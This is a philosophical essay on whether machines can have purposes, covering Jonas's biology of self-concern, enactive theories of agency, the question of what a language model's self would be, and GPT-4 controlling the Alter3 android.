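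On a more plausible reading, self-concern is a background condition, meaning that nothing else can matter to a being unless it is concerned with its own existence. The survival thesis depends on this constitutive claim, and the pilot's love for his children is no counterexample to it. However, the series of whys can't establish the claim, because a background condition isn't one of the reasons in the series. Jonas needs a separate argument for it.

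Di Paolo finds a gap at the same place. He thinks Jonas has a firm argument about metabolism, where an organism's activity itself divides what helps it to continue from what does not, but only an intuitive one about animals. He asks whether the values that come with a new form of life, such as sex or care for offspring, could go beyond the value of survival from which they arose, and concludes that Jonas does not say. If new values can become independent of metabolism, a machine may be able to have aims of its own without metabolising. Otherwise, building such a machine may require building something close to an organism.

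Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux defend Jonas against the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who thought Jonas's biology showed only that life has an interest in continuing. In their reading, an organism preserves itself by changing and is always reaching beyond its present state, so self-preservation never meant staying the same or merely surviving. In Jonas's ethics, likewise, people have a duty to ensure both that human beings exist in the future and that they can live in a truly human way.

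This reading makes it less surprising that living things come to care about more than staying alive, but it also weakens the link between self-concern and bodily survival. If self-concern includes reaching beyond oneself, the pilot's devotion to his children may count as self-concern, but so might almost any devotion. The claim that every purpose depends on self-concern would then rule out very little.

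### What living things know from within

An older difficulty concerns metabolism itself. A candle flame, like an organism, lasts only as long as it takes in new material and gives off waste. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so its existence depends on its own activity, and a draught can end it. Hardly anyone thinks the flame is concerned about going out, so Jonas needs something that a bacterium has and a flame lacks.

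Jonas argues that behind an organism's continuing form there is an "internal identity", a self that continues. He admits that physics would not reveal this self. In *The Phenomenon of Life* he imagines an observer who knows all the laws of physics and follows every particle. He argues that this observer would see matter passing through a region of space and would have no reason to regard the organism as a real individual. Jonas holds that "life can be known only by life". On his view, we can recognize the organism as an individual because we are living bodies ourselves and have "inside knowledge" of what it is to be one.

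This knowledge is weak evidence about machines. We can conclude from it that at least one kind of living thing has purposes, but not that nothing else does, since nobody has experienced being a machine and found no purpose there. Jonas's own thought experiment makes the problem worse. He imagines an observer without a body who could know all of physics and still miss the inner life of an organism. If that is possible, a living observer might know all about a machine's workings and miss an inner life of another sort. This is no reason to think that machines have an inner life, but it means that our failure to find one proves little.

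It is also unclear what a person knows from the inside. He feels hunger and wants to eat, but does not feel the exchange of molecules in his cells. He therefore can't tell from experience whether he has purposes because he metabolises, because he has a nervous system, or because of what he has learned.

Interpreters disagree about how much of Jonas's account rests on this appeal. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward, whose criticism Sachs discusses, accuse him of "antiscientific anthropomorphism" because he starts from what people know about themselves and applies it to all of life. Their main concern was the enactive school, which had adopted his ideas, and they allowed that science might one day explain natural purposes another way.

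Some passages in Jonas look like projection. In his 1944 letters, he writes that when a single-celled creature touches another body, it is affected "in terms of sensation" and feels itself in the stimulus. He offers no evidence that such a creature feels anything, so his step from biological self-concern to felt concern is unsupported.

*Encounter and Otherness*, a critical reading of Jonas's account of metabolism, finds the charge of projection partly misguided. On this reading, Jonas can also appeal to our encounters with other living things. *The Phenomenon of Life* says too little about these encounters, but *Organism and Freedom*, an earlier manuscript that a publisher rejected, fills some of the gaps. Someone who pokes a lizard and watches it run sees a creature fleeing, without first observing a moving object and then inferring an inner life by comparing it with himself. Even so, *Encounter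 and Otherness* concludes that Jonas's account needs ideas from outside his own work, because it doesn't adequately recognize how different other creatures are from us.

The appeal to encounters describes well how people recognise life, but it does not show that they are always right. People also see intention in simple moving shapes, and many readily see it in a robot walking to its charger. If the impression of meeting a purposeful being counted as proof, some machines would also qualify as purposeful.

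A different defence relies on an analysis of metabolism rather than a comparison with our own experience. An organism must act to metabolise, its activity aims at something it does not yet have, and it must select some things and avoid others. Jonas held that such selection requires sensitivity, and that we can understand metabolism as something an organism does only if we credit the organism with a self. The move from selection to sensitivity is the weak point, because a target-seeking torpedo also selects among signals. Even if we couldn't understand organisms without thinking of them as selves, that might be a fact about our understanding rather than about organisms.

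### Purpose as a kind of organisation

Sachs thinks Jonas was right about the torpedo but wrong to conclude that science has no room for purpose. He relies on the organisational approach, which Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and other theorists of biology developed. This approach explains the difference between a flame and a bacterium without appealing to inside knowledge.

The central concept is a constraint, something that limits what a process can do, as a pipe limits where water can flow. A cell's membrane is a constraint that keeps the cell's chemicals close enough to react, and some of those reactions repair the membrane. In an organism, each constraint of this kind depends on at least one other and helps maintain at least one other. The theory's term for this is closure. The organism is closed only in this respect, since energy and material still have to flow through it.

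A flame keeps itself going, but it has little control over the conditions that make this possible. For example, it can't find another candle. Water heated from below forms regular rolling patterns, but these don't help maintain the source of heat. A cell, however, controls some of the conditions of its own existence by absorbing new sources of energy and getting rid of toxic waste.

This gives Sachs a causal account of needful freedom. Closure makes the organism partly free by protecting it from many changes around it, and its dependence on a flow of energy makes it needy. Cyberneticists were right to look for the source of purpose in circular causation, but they chose the wrong kind. In the torpedo, information circulates through a structure that stays the same, whereas an organism's activity helps produce the structure that carries it out. Sachs therefore advises enactive researchers to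 base their science on the organisational approach rather than on Jonas's appeal to experience, though he leaves open whether that appeal has a place in a broader philosophy of nature.

His account improves on Jonas's because biologists can investigate whether a system maintains the constraints it depends on, whereas nobody can inspect an internal identity. Sachs says that machines lack this kind of organisation. That is true of the torpedo and the server agent, whose programs do not produce the computers they run on, but this is because of how engineers have built them, and the definition of closure does not exclude systems made of metal.

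The account has gaps, some of which Sachs acknowledges. He says it is not entirely clear why adding more constraints should turn a self-organising system, such as a flame, into a self-determining one. He also grants that the theory may only identify the kind of causation that purpose depends on, without explaining how purpose arises from it.

A rival theory is that purposes come from natural selection. On this theory, a heart is for pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners leave descendants. Sachs objects that selection presupposes organisms that already pursue goals, so purpose can't have begun with selection. This may be correct about the first purposes on Earth, but it doesn't settle whether selection can later create purposes that no longer depend on survival. AI training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes to a network that improve its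 results. If a history of selection can be enough for a purpose, a trained model might have purposes without having a life to maintain.

Even in organisms, closure explains only a modest kind of purpose. A self-maintaining system has itself as its end, and a bacterium works towards that end without being settled on any course of action. The pilot's cells work towards the same end, but he also intends to sink the ship, and neither Jonas's account of metabolism nor the organisational approach explains how he came to have that intention.

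## Precarious living bodies and the enactive account of agency

Enactive researchers start where Jonas did, with a cell that has to keep itself going, and try to work up from there to beings like the pilot. But while Jonas appealed to what living things know from within, they look for conditions that a system either meets or fails, so a machine could in principle meet them too.

### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self and making, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own parts, which keep the network running, and the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

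Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a minimal model of a protocell, a simple forerunner of living cells. It contains three chemicals, A, B and C, takes in food, F, and gives off waste, W:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Each round turns one molecule of A into two, as long as food comes in. The M molecules form a membrane, which encloses the reactions and controls how fast food enters. If food enters too fast, the cell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the reactions gradually stop. B also has to produce M quickly enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay.

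The reactions can therefore go well or badly for the protocell. Enactivists use "norm" to mean a way things have to go for the system to continue. The protocell's norms come from how its own reactions depend on one another, so nobody has to set them from outside, the way an engineer sets a thermostat's target temperature.

In their early work on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela described living systems as purposeless machines, but Varela later changed his mind. Morioka (2023) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* that Andreas Weber and Varela, in a paper published in 2002 after Varela's death, presented autopoiesis as the empirical basis for Jonas's philosophy. They concluded that even a single cell has a basic purpose, which is to maintain its own identity.

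### Adaptivity and the swimming bacterium

Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone could not support this conclusion. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a network either keeps producing itself or stops. A cell might survive a hot day because it was robust, without registering that the heat had brought it closer to death. For such a cell, autopoiesis would distinguish living from dying, but not doing better from doing worse while alive.

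Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity. Every living system has viability limits, the bounds on its internal state beyond which it ceases to exist as that system. An adaptive system can, at least sometimes, register that it is drifting towards one of these limits and act to slow or reverse the drift before crossing it.

Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, add that this requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the processes it regulates and can switch between alternatives as conditions change. They don't count a liquid that takes the shape of its container as adaptive, because nothing can go wrong for the liquid. They also exclude a remote-controlled robot, because the operator does the adapting.

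The school's usual example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It can't steer towards sugar, but it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier and tumbles less often while the level is rising. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the bacterium gradually moves up the gradient.

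Sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism breaks the sugar down and uses the energy to rebuild the bacterium, including the parts it swims with. A chemist could describe the sugar in the water without mentioning food, and an engineer could build a tiny robot that followed the same swimming rule without needing sugar to maintain itself. Enactive researchers use the term "sense-making" for the way things around a system acquire value for it because it has to maintain itself. They don't have to assume that the bacterium feels anything.

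This account allows for mistakes. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use, because they fit the same receptors as useful ones. This is an error by the standard of its metabolism, whereas under a purely behavioural definition of a goal, like the one Rosenblueth and colleagues gave, the useless chemical would be another goal. However, the example also shows that receptors shaped by natural selection can control the swimming without any check on the state of the metabolism. A bacterium whose swimming depends on that state is a better case for the enactive school.

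### Three conditions for being an agent

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned these ideas into a general test for agency. It starts from the everyday notion of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms, and draws three conditions from it. An agent must be an individual, be the source of its interaction with the environment, and act according to norms that come from the agent itself.

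Individuality means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary because it produces its own.

It is harder to say what makes an agent the source of an interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues considered whether the agent must supply the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These have trouble telling someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls, because gravity dominates almost the whole descent in both cases. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect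 each other. In slightly simplified notation, their formulation is:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), over a period T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each affects the other. The asymmetry comes from the change in p, which depends on the agent's state. The diver replaces the support of solid ground with free fall by jumping, whereas the person who slips makes no such change.

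The last condition excludes movements such as the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The tremor comes from the patient's own body but does not answer to any norm of the patient's. Barandiaran and colleagues compared five cases:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
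| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten's body determines that warmth is good for it, but its mother does the warming, so the kitten is not the agent in this interaction.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The self-maintaining network could consist of chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), notes that the three conditions do not mention life. She argues that the enactive account can therefore show that some groups and some combinations of people and machines are autonomous agents, which accounts based on intention cannot do. If she is right, meeting the enactive conditions is not the same as being able to intend, and enactivists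 still have to explain intention.

### What an enactive machine would need

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied the account to engineering in a 2008 paper, "Enactive Artificial Intelligence", which Morioka presents as an attempt to bring Jonas's idea of metabolism into AI. They asked how features of the world could matter from a machine's own point of view, not only its designer's. They argued that a robot can have a body and a close link between sensing and moving, which robotics researchers had hoped would be enough, and still pursue only a goal that somebody gave it.

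The enactive account sets two requirements for agency in a machine. The machine must generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description, and it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability limit. The warehouse android fails the first requirement because it does not produce itself through its own activity. It seems to come close to the second, because it goes to the charger before its battery is flat. But engineers chose the battery level, and without an identity of its own, the android has no viability limit of its own to guide its behavior.

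An engineer can't meet the first requirement by installing an identity, because the machine has to generate its own. The engineer could at most set up conditions in which one might form. However, Froese and Ziemke's requirements don't mention cells or carbon, and the phrase "at some level of description" allows for a machine that maintains something other than a metabolism.

### From swimming to planning a journey

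Suppose a woman decides in January to visit her brother in June. She buys a ticket, asks a neighbour to feed the cat, and turns down an invitation for the same week. She is settled on going, and this guides what she does for months, though the visit may do nothing for her survival.

Nothing in the bacterium corresponds to this. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it doesn't have access to its own movement through space. It senses only a sugar level that rises and falls as its flagella turn, and only someone watching through a microscope sees it move up the gradient. They also use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably in their definition, and leave the differences between goals, intentions and plans to a theory of more elaborate agents. Barandiaran writes that bacteria are "a long way from holding genuine intentions".

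One proposal for closing the gap is that agents gradually gain a richer grasp of space and time. According to a theory that Barandiaran and colleagues cite, honeybees find their way back to the hive by restoring a remembered sequence of views, which requires a sense of order but not of distance. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances. People add symbols, which let them think about space and time abstractly. This helps to explain how the woman can think ahead to June, but not why visiting her brother is worth doing, or what it takes for her to decide to go.

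Barandiaran and Moreno argue that behaviour could not keep growing more complex until animals had a nervous system, whose activity is partly decoupled from metabolism. This decoupling lets an animal respond to much more than the chemical state of its cells. It also makes the enactive position harder to defend, because the more independent the nervous system becomes, the less reason there is to assume that its norms are still those of metabolism.

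Barandiaran answers that all agency, including human agency, follows the same underlying logic. In a bacterium moving up a sugar gradient and in a person looking for a glass of water, an organised whole picks out and amplifies small fluctuations among its parts and channels them towards what it needs. The glass of water is a convenient example because thirst is a bodily need, whereas the woman's visit to her brother is not an obvious response to any such need. Even if the same logic applies to her, it is too general to explain what she has that the bacterium lacks.

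### Habits that keep themselves going

Some enactivists have concluded that metabolism is not the only source of norms. In a 2010 essay on robotics, Di Paolo suggested that what a robot preserves might be a way of behaving, or habit, rather than a metabolism. A habit is precarious in roughly the way a cell is, since it tends to fade unless its own activity keeps it going.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that cuts it deeper. Each repetition strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that make the next repetition likely, and may change the surroundings too, as when someone always leaves the keys on the same hook. What a habit needs to continue can differ from what the body needs. Smoking, for instance, keeps itself going while damaging the smoker's lungs.

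Barandiaran and Rama think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. An identity appears only when many habits depend on one another, so that carrying out one can support or undermine the others. Such a network has its own viability limits. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. She tries the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, although water would have quenched her thirst. The drink matters to her because it is tied to her comfort, her memories and her way of being with friends.

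Enactivists also need to explain how an agent can fail to reach a goal. Researchers often describe a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move. But if a goal were wherever a system ends up, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama therefore require that the goal shape the behaviour from the beginning, and that the agent be able to compensate for disturbances or try other means. Success or failure must also affect what the agent does next. A faulty washing machine that repeats its programme endlessly does not meet these requirements.

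They apply the requirements to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants between about eight and twelve months old. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there at least three times. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again. Infants do much better if they stand for the B trials instead of sitting, and they make no consistent error when the task requires only looking. These variations suggest that the infant's practised reach towards A overrides its more recent memory of B, and that it has not simply forgotten where the toy is.

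Barandiaran and Rama see a conflict between norms here. The habit of reaching to A tends only to repeat itself, while the infant is also trying to get the toy. The search counts as a mistake because the movements are badly coordinated with that goal, not because it brings the infant closer to death.

The evidence that the infant's behaviour is goal-directed is fairly good but incomplete. Infants redirect their reach when someone moves the target, and they look at the adult more after searching in the wrong place. However, Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on whether infants who fail at A go straight on to try B, and relied on what experimental psychologists had told them. The error is also weak evidence that norms come from a self-maintaining web of habits, because a mathematical model with nothing at stake reproduces it. In the model, traces of past reaches compete with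 a fading memory of the toy.

Barandiaran and Rama do not credit the infant with full intentional control in this task, because they reserve intentional agency for a being that can reshape its own field of norms by committing to some goals, prioritizing others and choosing between ways of pursuing them. The woman does this when she buys her ticket and turns down the invitation. This account is the closest the school comes to explaining intention, because it resembles the idea of being settled on a course of action. But Barandiaran and Rama do not show how a web of habits produces the ability to make commitments, or why only a self-maintaining system could have it.

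The amendment weakens step 4, which requires the stake to be the possible end of a living body or of something enough like one. If a web of habits can be precarious, then someone can have a stake in a way of life, and the scholar's loss of reputation may count after all. Habits of sensing and moving still need a body to carry them out, and an animal's habits also depend on its metabolism. But this dependence doesn't show that the habits exist for the sake of the body, just as a pianist's need for her hands doesn't show that she plays for their sake.

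Step 3 fares better, because something's continued existence is still at stake. Barandiaran and Rama put maintaining the whole sensorimotor organisation at the top of the hierarchy of goals and treat every other goal as a means to it. This is open to the same objection as Jonas's view, which was illustrated by the pilot who loves his children. A man who decides to give up drinking, leave his friends and start again in another town intends to break up much of his web of habits. If the reply is that the web maintains itself by changing, then the requirement of self-maintenance would rule out very little, as with Jonas's self-concern.

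### Pendulums and swingball

Widening the account beyond metabolism also makes it harder to exclude systems that plainly have no purposes. Nave (2022) raises this problem in *Every body's gotta eat*, a thesis sympathetic to the enactive school. If maintaining oneself means returning to a stable state after a disturbance, then a pendulum that settles after a push maintains itself. Nave directs this objection mainly at the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which explains living things as systems that persist by avoiding surprising states, but she thinks enactive definitions have a similar weakness.

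Those definitions usually require a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down on their own. The water cycle appears to qualify, since rain depends on evaporation, which depends on fallen rain. Nave also imagines a robot playing swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The ball stops circling unless the robot hits it, and the robot's arm stops moving unless the ball comes past. If the robot adjusts its stroke to the wind, the pair also looks adaptive. Yet it would be strange to say that the robot and ball together have a purpose of their own.

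Barandiaran rules out tornadoes because a tornado can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. This argument is weaker against a robot that adjusts to the wind. To solve this problem, Nave requires closure of constraints, a condition that Sachs took from the organisational approach. Under this condition, a system's activity must rebuild the structures that channel that activity. The swingball pair fails because neither the robot nor the ball helps to secure the robot's electricity, and because both stay intact when the power goes off, like Jonas's torpedo in storage.

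Some living things can survive a long pause too. Clinics freeze human embryos for years, which practically stops their metabolism, and some later grow into healthy children. Nave could answer that a frozen embryo isn't doing anything, and that it depends on its own activity again once it thaws. The condition still separates organisms from pendulums, the water cycle and the swingball robot better than the looser definitions do.

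It is less clear that a web of habits passes. Barandiaran and Rama argue that it does, because sensing and moving shape the nerve connections, muscles and surroundings that make later sensing and moving possible. But someone who has not ridden a bicycle for ten years can usually still ride one, so some habits last a long time without practice. Also, cells maintain the nerve connections, not the habit itself. By Nave's standard, a web of habits is at best a partial case, and the clear cases are metabolising bodies.

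Nave's condition ties the stake back to metabolism, so a defender of step 4 might welcome it. But metabolic norms don't explain the woman's decision to visit her brother, just as they didn't explain the pilot's intention to sink the ship.

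## Language models alone and language models in robot bodies

Before we can ask whether a language model cares about its survival, we have to say what it is that would survive. This is easy for a bacterium, because its membrane encloses the thing that lives or dies. It is much less clear what would count as the server agent's body, or as its end.

### What could die

It is also unclear what the word "I" refers to when a language model uses it. Shanahan (2025) goes through the candidates in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. He calls language models disembodied because, although they run on physical computers in data centres, they have no body in one place through which they continuously perceive and act in a world they share with others. He thinks a person's living body can reasonably serve as the site of the self. Whatever plays that role in a language model is also a candidate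 for what might die.

One candidate is the trained model, meaning the design of the network together with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are a file that can be copied exactly, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. A company could store the file for ten years without running it, then load it and have the same model. The weights would cease to exist if every copy were destroyed, but they don't have to do anything to keep existing.

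The running process that computes the text comes closer to something that can die, because it ends when somebody switches off the machines. But a single process may serve many users at once, so there may be one candidate here or thousands. The process can also stop without harm, because a language model computes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its operators could stop it after any token, use the hardware for something else for a month, and then resume without changing the text. Shanahan contrasts this with a mouse running from a cat. Nobody can pause the mouse, and even if someone could, the cat would keep chasing it.

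A single conversation seems more like an individual, since it has a beginning and a history. Shanahan imagines a user who objects that the model claimed, in another window, to feel happiness just as people do. The model could reasonably deny having said so, if "I" means the model in this conversation. But a model that says an exchange will help it improve must mean something larger by "I", because any improvement would come from later training. A conversation is also just a transcript and a program that can continue it. A user can copy it, edit it, continue it differently from an earlier point, or give the transcript to a different model. If the user makes two copies and deletes one, it is hard to say whether anything has died.

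A language model also plays a character, such as a helpful assistant. Shanahan holds that the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one. A character can die in a story while the program keeps running, and the user can bring the character back by returning to an earlier point. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) regards an agent's professed desire to preserve itself as mere role play, because the agent has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, and so no self worth preserving.

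Shanahan concludes that every candidate for the model's self dissolves on close examination, and notes that David Hume and other philosophers came to a similar conclusion about the human self. So failing to find a self in a system can't show that nothing is at stake for it. If it did, nothing would be at stake for people either. The relevant fact for the survival thesis is that a human body has to keep itself going, whether or not anyone can find a self in it. The weights, the process, the conversation and the character don't maintain themselves, which is why people can copy and pause them so easily.

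The chatbots in Shanahan's discussion date from about 2024 and have no tools and no memory from one conversation to the next. The server agent has both. Its memory makes it clearer which thing is the agent, but doesn't make that thing precarious. If its operators wiped its records of earlier incidents, it would probably diagnose the next one more slowly, but that would be a loss to the shop, and the operators can back up the records like any other file.

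Shanahan suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might one day justify talk of an agent's needs and desires, but he is already willing to speak of its intentions. An agent that can plan and use tools may send real emails and buy real goods for its user, and in this narrow setting he sees little difference between playing the part of an assistant and being one. He writes that such an agent fulfils its intentions, although they reflect no needs of its own. Anyone who accepts the survival thesis has to say that Shanahan is using the word "intentions" loosely.

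### Denials that language models act

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the enactive school's conditions of agency to language models. They ask whether a model like ChatGPT is an individual, has norms of its own, and is the source of its interaction with the world. Like Shanahan, they have difficulty identifying what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the underlying hardware, whose continued existence doesn't depend on what it computes or whether it computes anything. None of these produces or maintains itself, and people do the maintenance.

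The model's norms also come from outside. In training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers choose this measure of error, and the model does not use it after training. Barandiaran and Almendros call the model a "library-that-talks" and its output "purpose-structured" rather than purposeful. A recipe from a language model has the order of a purposeful activity because the model learned from people who cooked for a purpose, and further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible.

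Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about whether a model can be the source of an interaction. A model on its own only reacts to a prompt, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly determines its own later output. Engineers strengthen this effect by adding memory, planning, tools and checks on earlier output. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They think a model with such additions is less purely reactive but still has no individuality or norms of its own.

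Barandiaran and Almendros make a strong case on individuality, but their case on norms combines two claims: that nothing is at risk for the model if it fails, and that a model never notices its mistakes unless somebody asks about them. The second is no longer true of language agents, which now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves explain why this would be impossible without correcting errors. Small mistakes pile up when nobody is supervising, so a baker who gets 98% of the steps right may still end up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Anyone who denies that language agents act now has to argue from how they are constituted, because their performance no longer supports the denial.

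This kind of progress is a bigger problem for Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), who argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI lacks even the basic agency of a bacterium, partly because it is rigid and cannot adapt to new contexts. An agent that tracks down a fault nobody has described to it is adapting to a new context. They also argue that designers and training data impose an AI system's objectives, which is a point about its constitution. They compare AI systems in this respect to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. The comparison may help to show that AI lacks full autonomy, but not that it lacks intentions, because people with an oppressive upbringing still have intentions.

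In their 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson compare language models with maps, which don't know the way home, and abacuses, which have no debts to pay. In their view, language models are also tools, which perform our tasks and none of their own. They add that, strictly speaking, the models don't do anything.

This is the idea of a borrowed purpose again, and Jonas's pilot, who serves a commander, is again a problem for it. Andreas Matthias similarly replies in Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* that soldiers and employees also act on other people's instructions, which shows that following instructions does not rule out agency. But soldiers also have needs, and these may be what lets them adopt an order as their own.

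In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to critics who dismiss language models as "just" something simple without specifying or substantiating the capacity they lack. Goddu and colleagues do specify one, knowledge of causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and red can predict the next green without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them. They argue that people learn about causes by making the changes they need and want to make. The example fits a model that only predicts text, but the server agent undoes an update and then checks whether the fault has gone, so it does more than predict from a fixed set of observations. The remaining objection is that the agent doesn't need or want the shop to reopen, but that is the point in dispute.

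In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) tries to explain why an algorithm could have no goals of its own. Like the enactivists, he traces an organism's goals to its production of itself, whereas people supply an algorithm's goals, data and computing environment. Engineers also separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such division, because its enzymes transcribe its genes, its genes code for those enzymes, and the enzymes fold into a working shape only under conditions that the whole cell maintains.

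Jaeger's contrast helps explain why programs are so easy to copy and pause. A program can be moved from one computer to another because it neither builds nor repairs the computer it runs on. He adds that putting the program in a robot does not change this, whatever sensors and limbs the robot has, as long as the program runs on an ordinary digital computer.

Some of Jaeger's other claims are weaker. He says that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, but AI agents that trace unexplained faults in software are evidence against this. He also says that the agency of living things requires neither cognition nor intention. A bacterium therefore has this agency without intending anything, and Jaeger would need a further argument to show that a system without this agency can't have intentions.

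The argument Durt, Froese and Fuchs make in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* does not depend on language models performing poorly. Using a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, they asked the language model GPT-3 whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. It replied that it had felt more anxious and had intrusive thoughts about the virus. Many people gave similar answers, but GPT-3's answer did not report experiences that anyone had actually had.

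Durt and colleagues attribute the answer to patterns in human language. People's experience and understanding shape how they speak and write, and they often express themselves by rearranging familiar patterns. A model can learn these patterns from text and rearrange them without having the experiences. Durt and colleagues accept that machines can now do much that Dreyfus thought impossible. They argue that the idea that human-like behaviour requires a human-like mind seemed unproblematic only while computers did not behave like people.

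This is a good reason not to infer fear or desire from what a model writes about itself, and the same caution applies to the sentence "I am going to restart the server". But the explanation only removes one piece of evidence for intention and does not show that intention is absent. It also explains the agent's words better than it explains how a plan guides hours of its work, and there is separate evidence of planning inside models.

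Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a rival theory readily counts language models as agents. On that theory, having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has made such an inference, and a language model can make it too. Millière and Buckner trace the disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If they are right, further benchmarks will not settle whether language models are agents.

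### GPT-4 in an android

One response to all these denials is to give the model a body, but philosophers have different reasons for requiring one. In the master's thesis *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) argues that agents need a body because they must be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. Engineers could meet that requirement with cameras and robotic arms. The survival thesis also requires the agent to care what happens to its body.

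*From text to motion* (2025) describes how researchers in Tokyo connected GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to Alter3, an android with 43 movable axes driven by compressed air. When a person types an instruction to pretend to be a snake, for example, GPT-4 expands it into about ten lines of exaggerated description, with narrowed eyes, a tilted head and shoulders moving in waves. In response to another prompt, GPT-4 turns each line into 20 to 30 lines of computer code that set the axes, each with a number from 0 to 255. This prompt includes the researchers' list of what the numbers do, such as 0 for eyebrows up and 255 for eyebrows down. A filter removes code that might cause errors before the android moves.

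The researchers had 124 people watch videos of nine generated movements and rate from 1 to 5 how well each one expressed its description. Random movements, shown with descriptions that GPT-4 had made up, scored significantly lower. Taking a selfie scored 2.7, and a scene in which someone at the cinema realises that he has been eating his neighbour's popcorn scored 3.9. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 has learned a good deal about human movement from text.

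Alter3 learns much less from its own body. It cannot sense exactly how high it has raised its hand, so a person watches and gives it corrections, such as to raise its left arm a bit higher when playing the guitar. After about five corrections the movement looked right, and the system stored the code for later use. The researchers say that Alter3 develops a "body schema" in this way, but it has a collection of programs corrected by a person watching it.

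In one experiment, GPT-4 received a picture from the cameras of the android Alter3. GPT-4 replied that the room was cluttered with cables and that it should organise the room, and the android waved its arms as if to clean. *From text to motion* presents this as a form of sense-making, which the enactive school ties to self-maintenance. That stretches the term too far, because untidy cables make no difference to whether Alter3 keeps running. The android is also badly suited to grasping them, and the norm of tidiness came from the people whose writing trained GPT-4. The researchers call the language model "non-autonomous", though they hope that the traces of human life in it might give a robot an autonomous way of life.

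In a companion study, *Minimal Self in Humanoid Robot “Alter3” Driven by Large Language Model*, Yoshida, Baba and colleagues (2024) looked for the beginnings of a self. They used the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's idea that a minimal self consists of a sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions, and a sense of ownership, which is the recognition that one's body is one's own.

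To test for a sense of agency, the researchers placed Alter3 in front of a mirror and prompted GPT-4 to determine whether it controlled the android. GPT-4 could order a movement, take a picture and compare the two. It answered correctly in eight of ten trials when the android obeyed, and in eight of ten when the android ignored the orders and moved at random. But when the researchers did not mention the mirror, GPT-4 identified the reflection as another robot that might be imitating it. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can usually detect whether its commands have an effect, as an engineer can when testing a crane by remote control.

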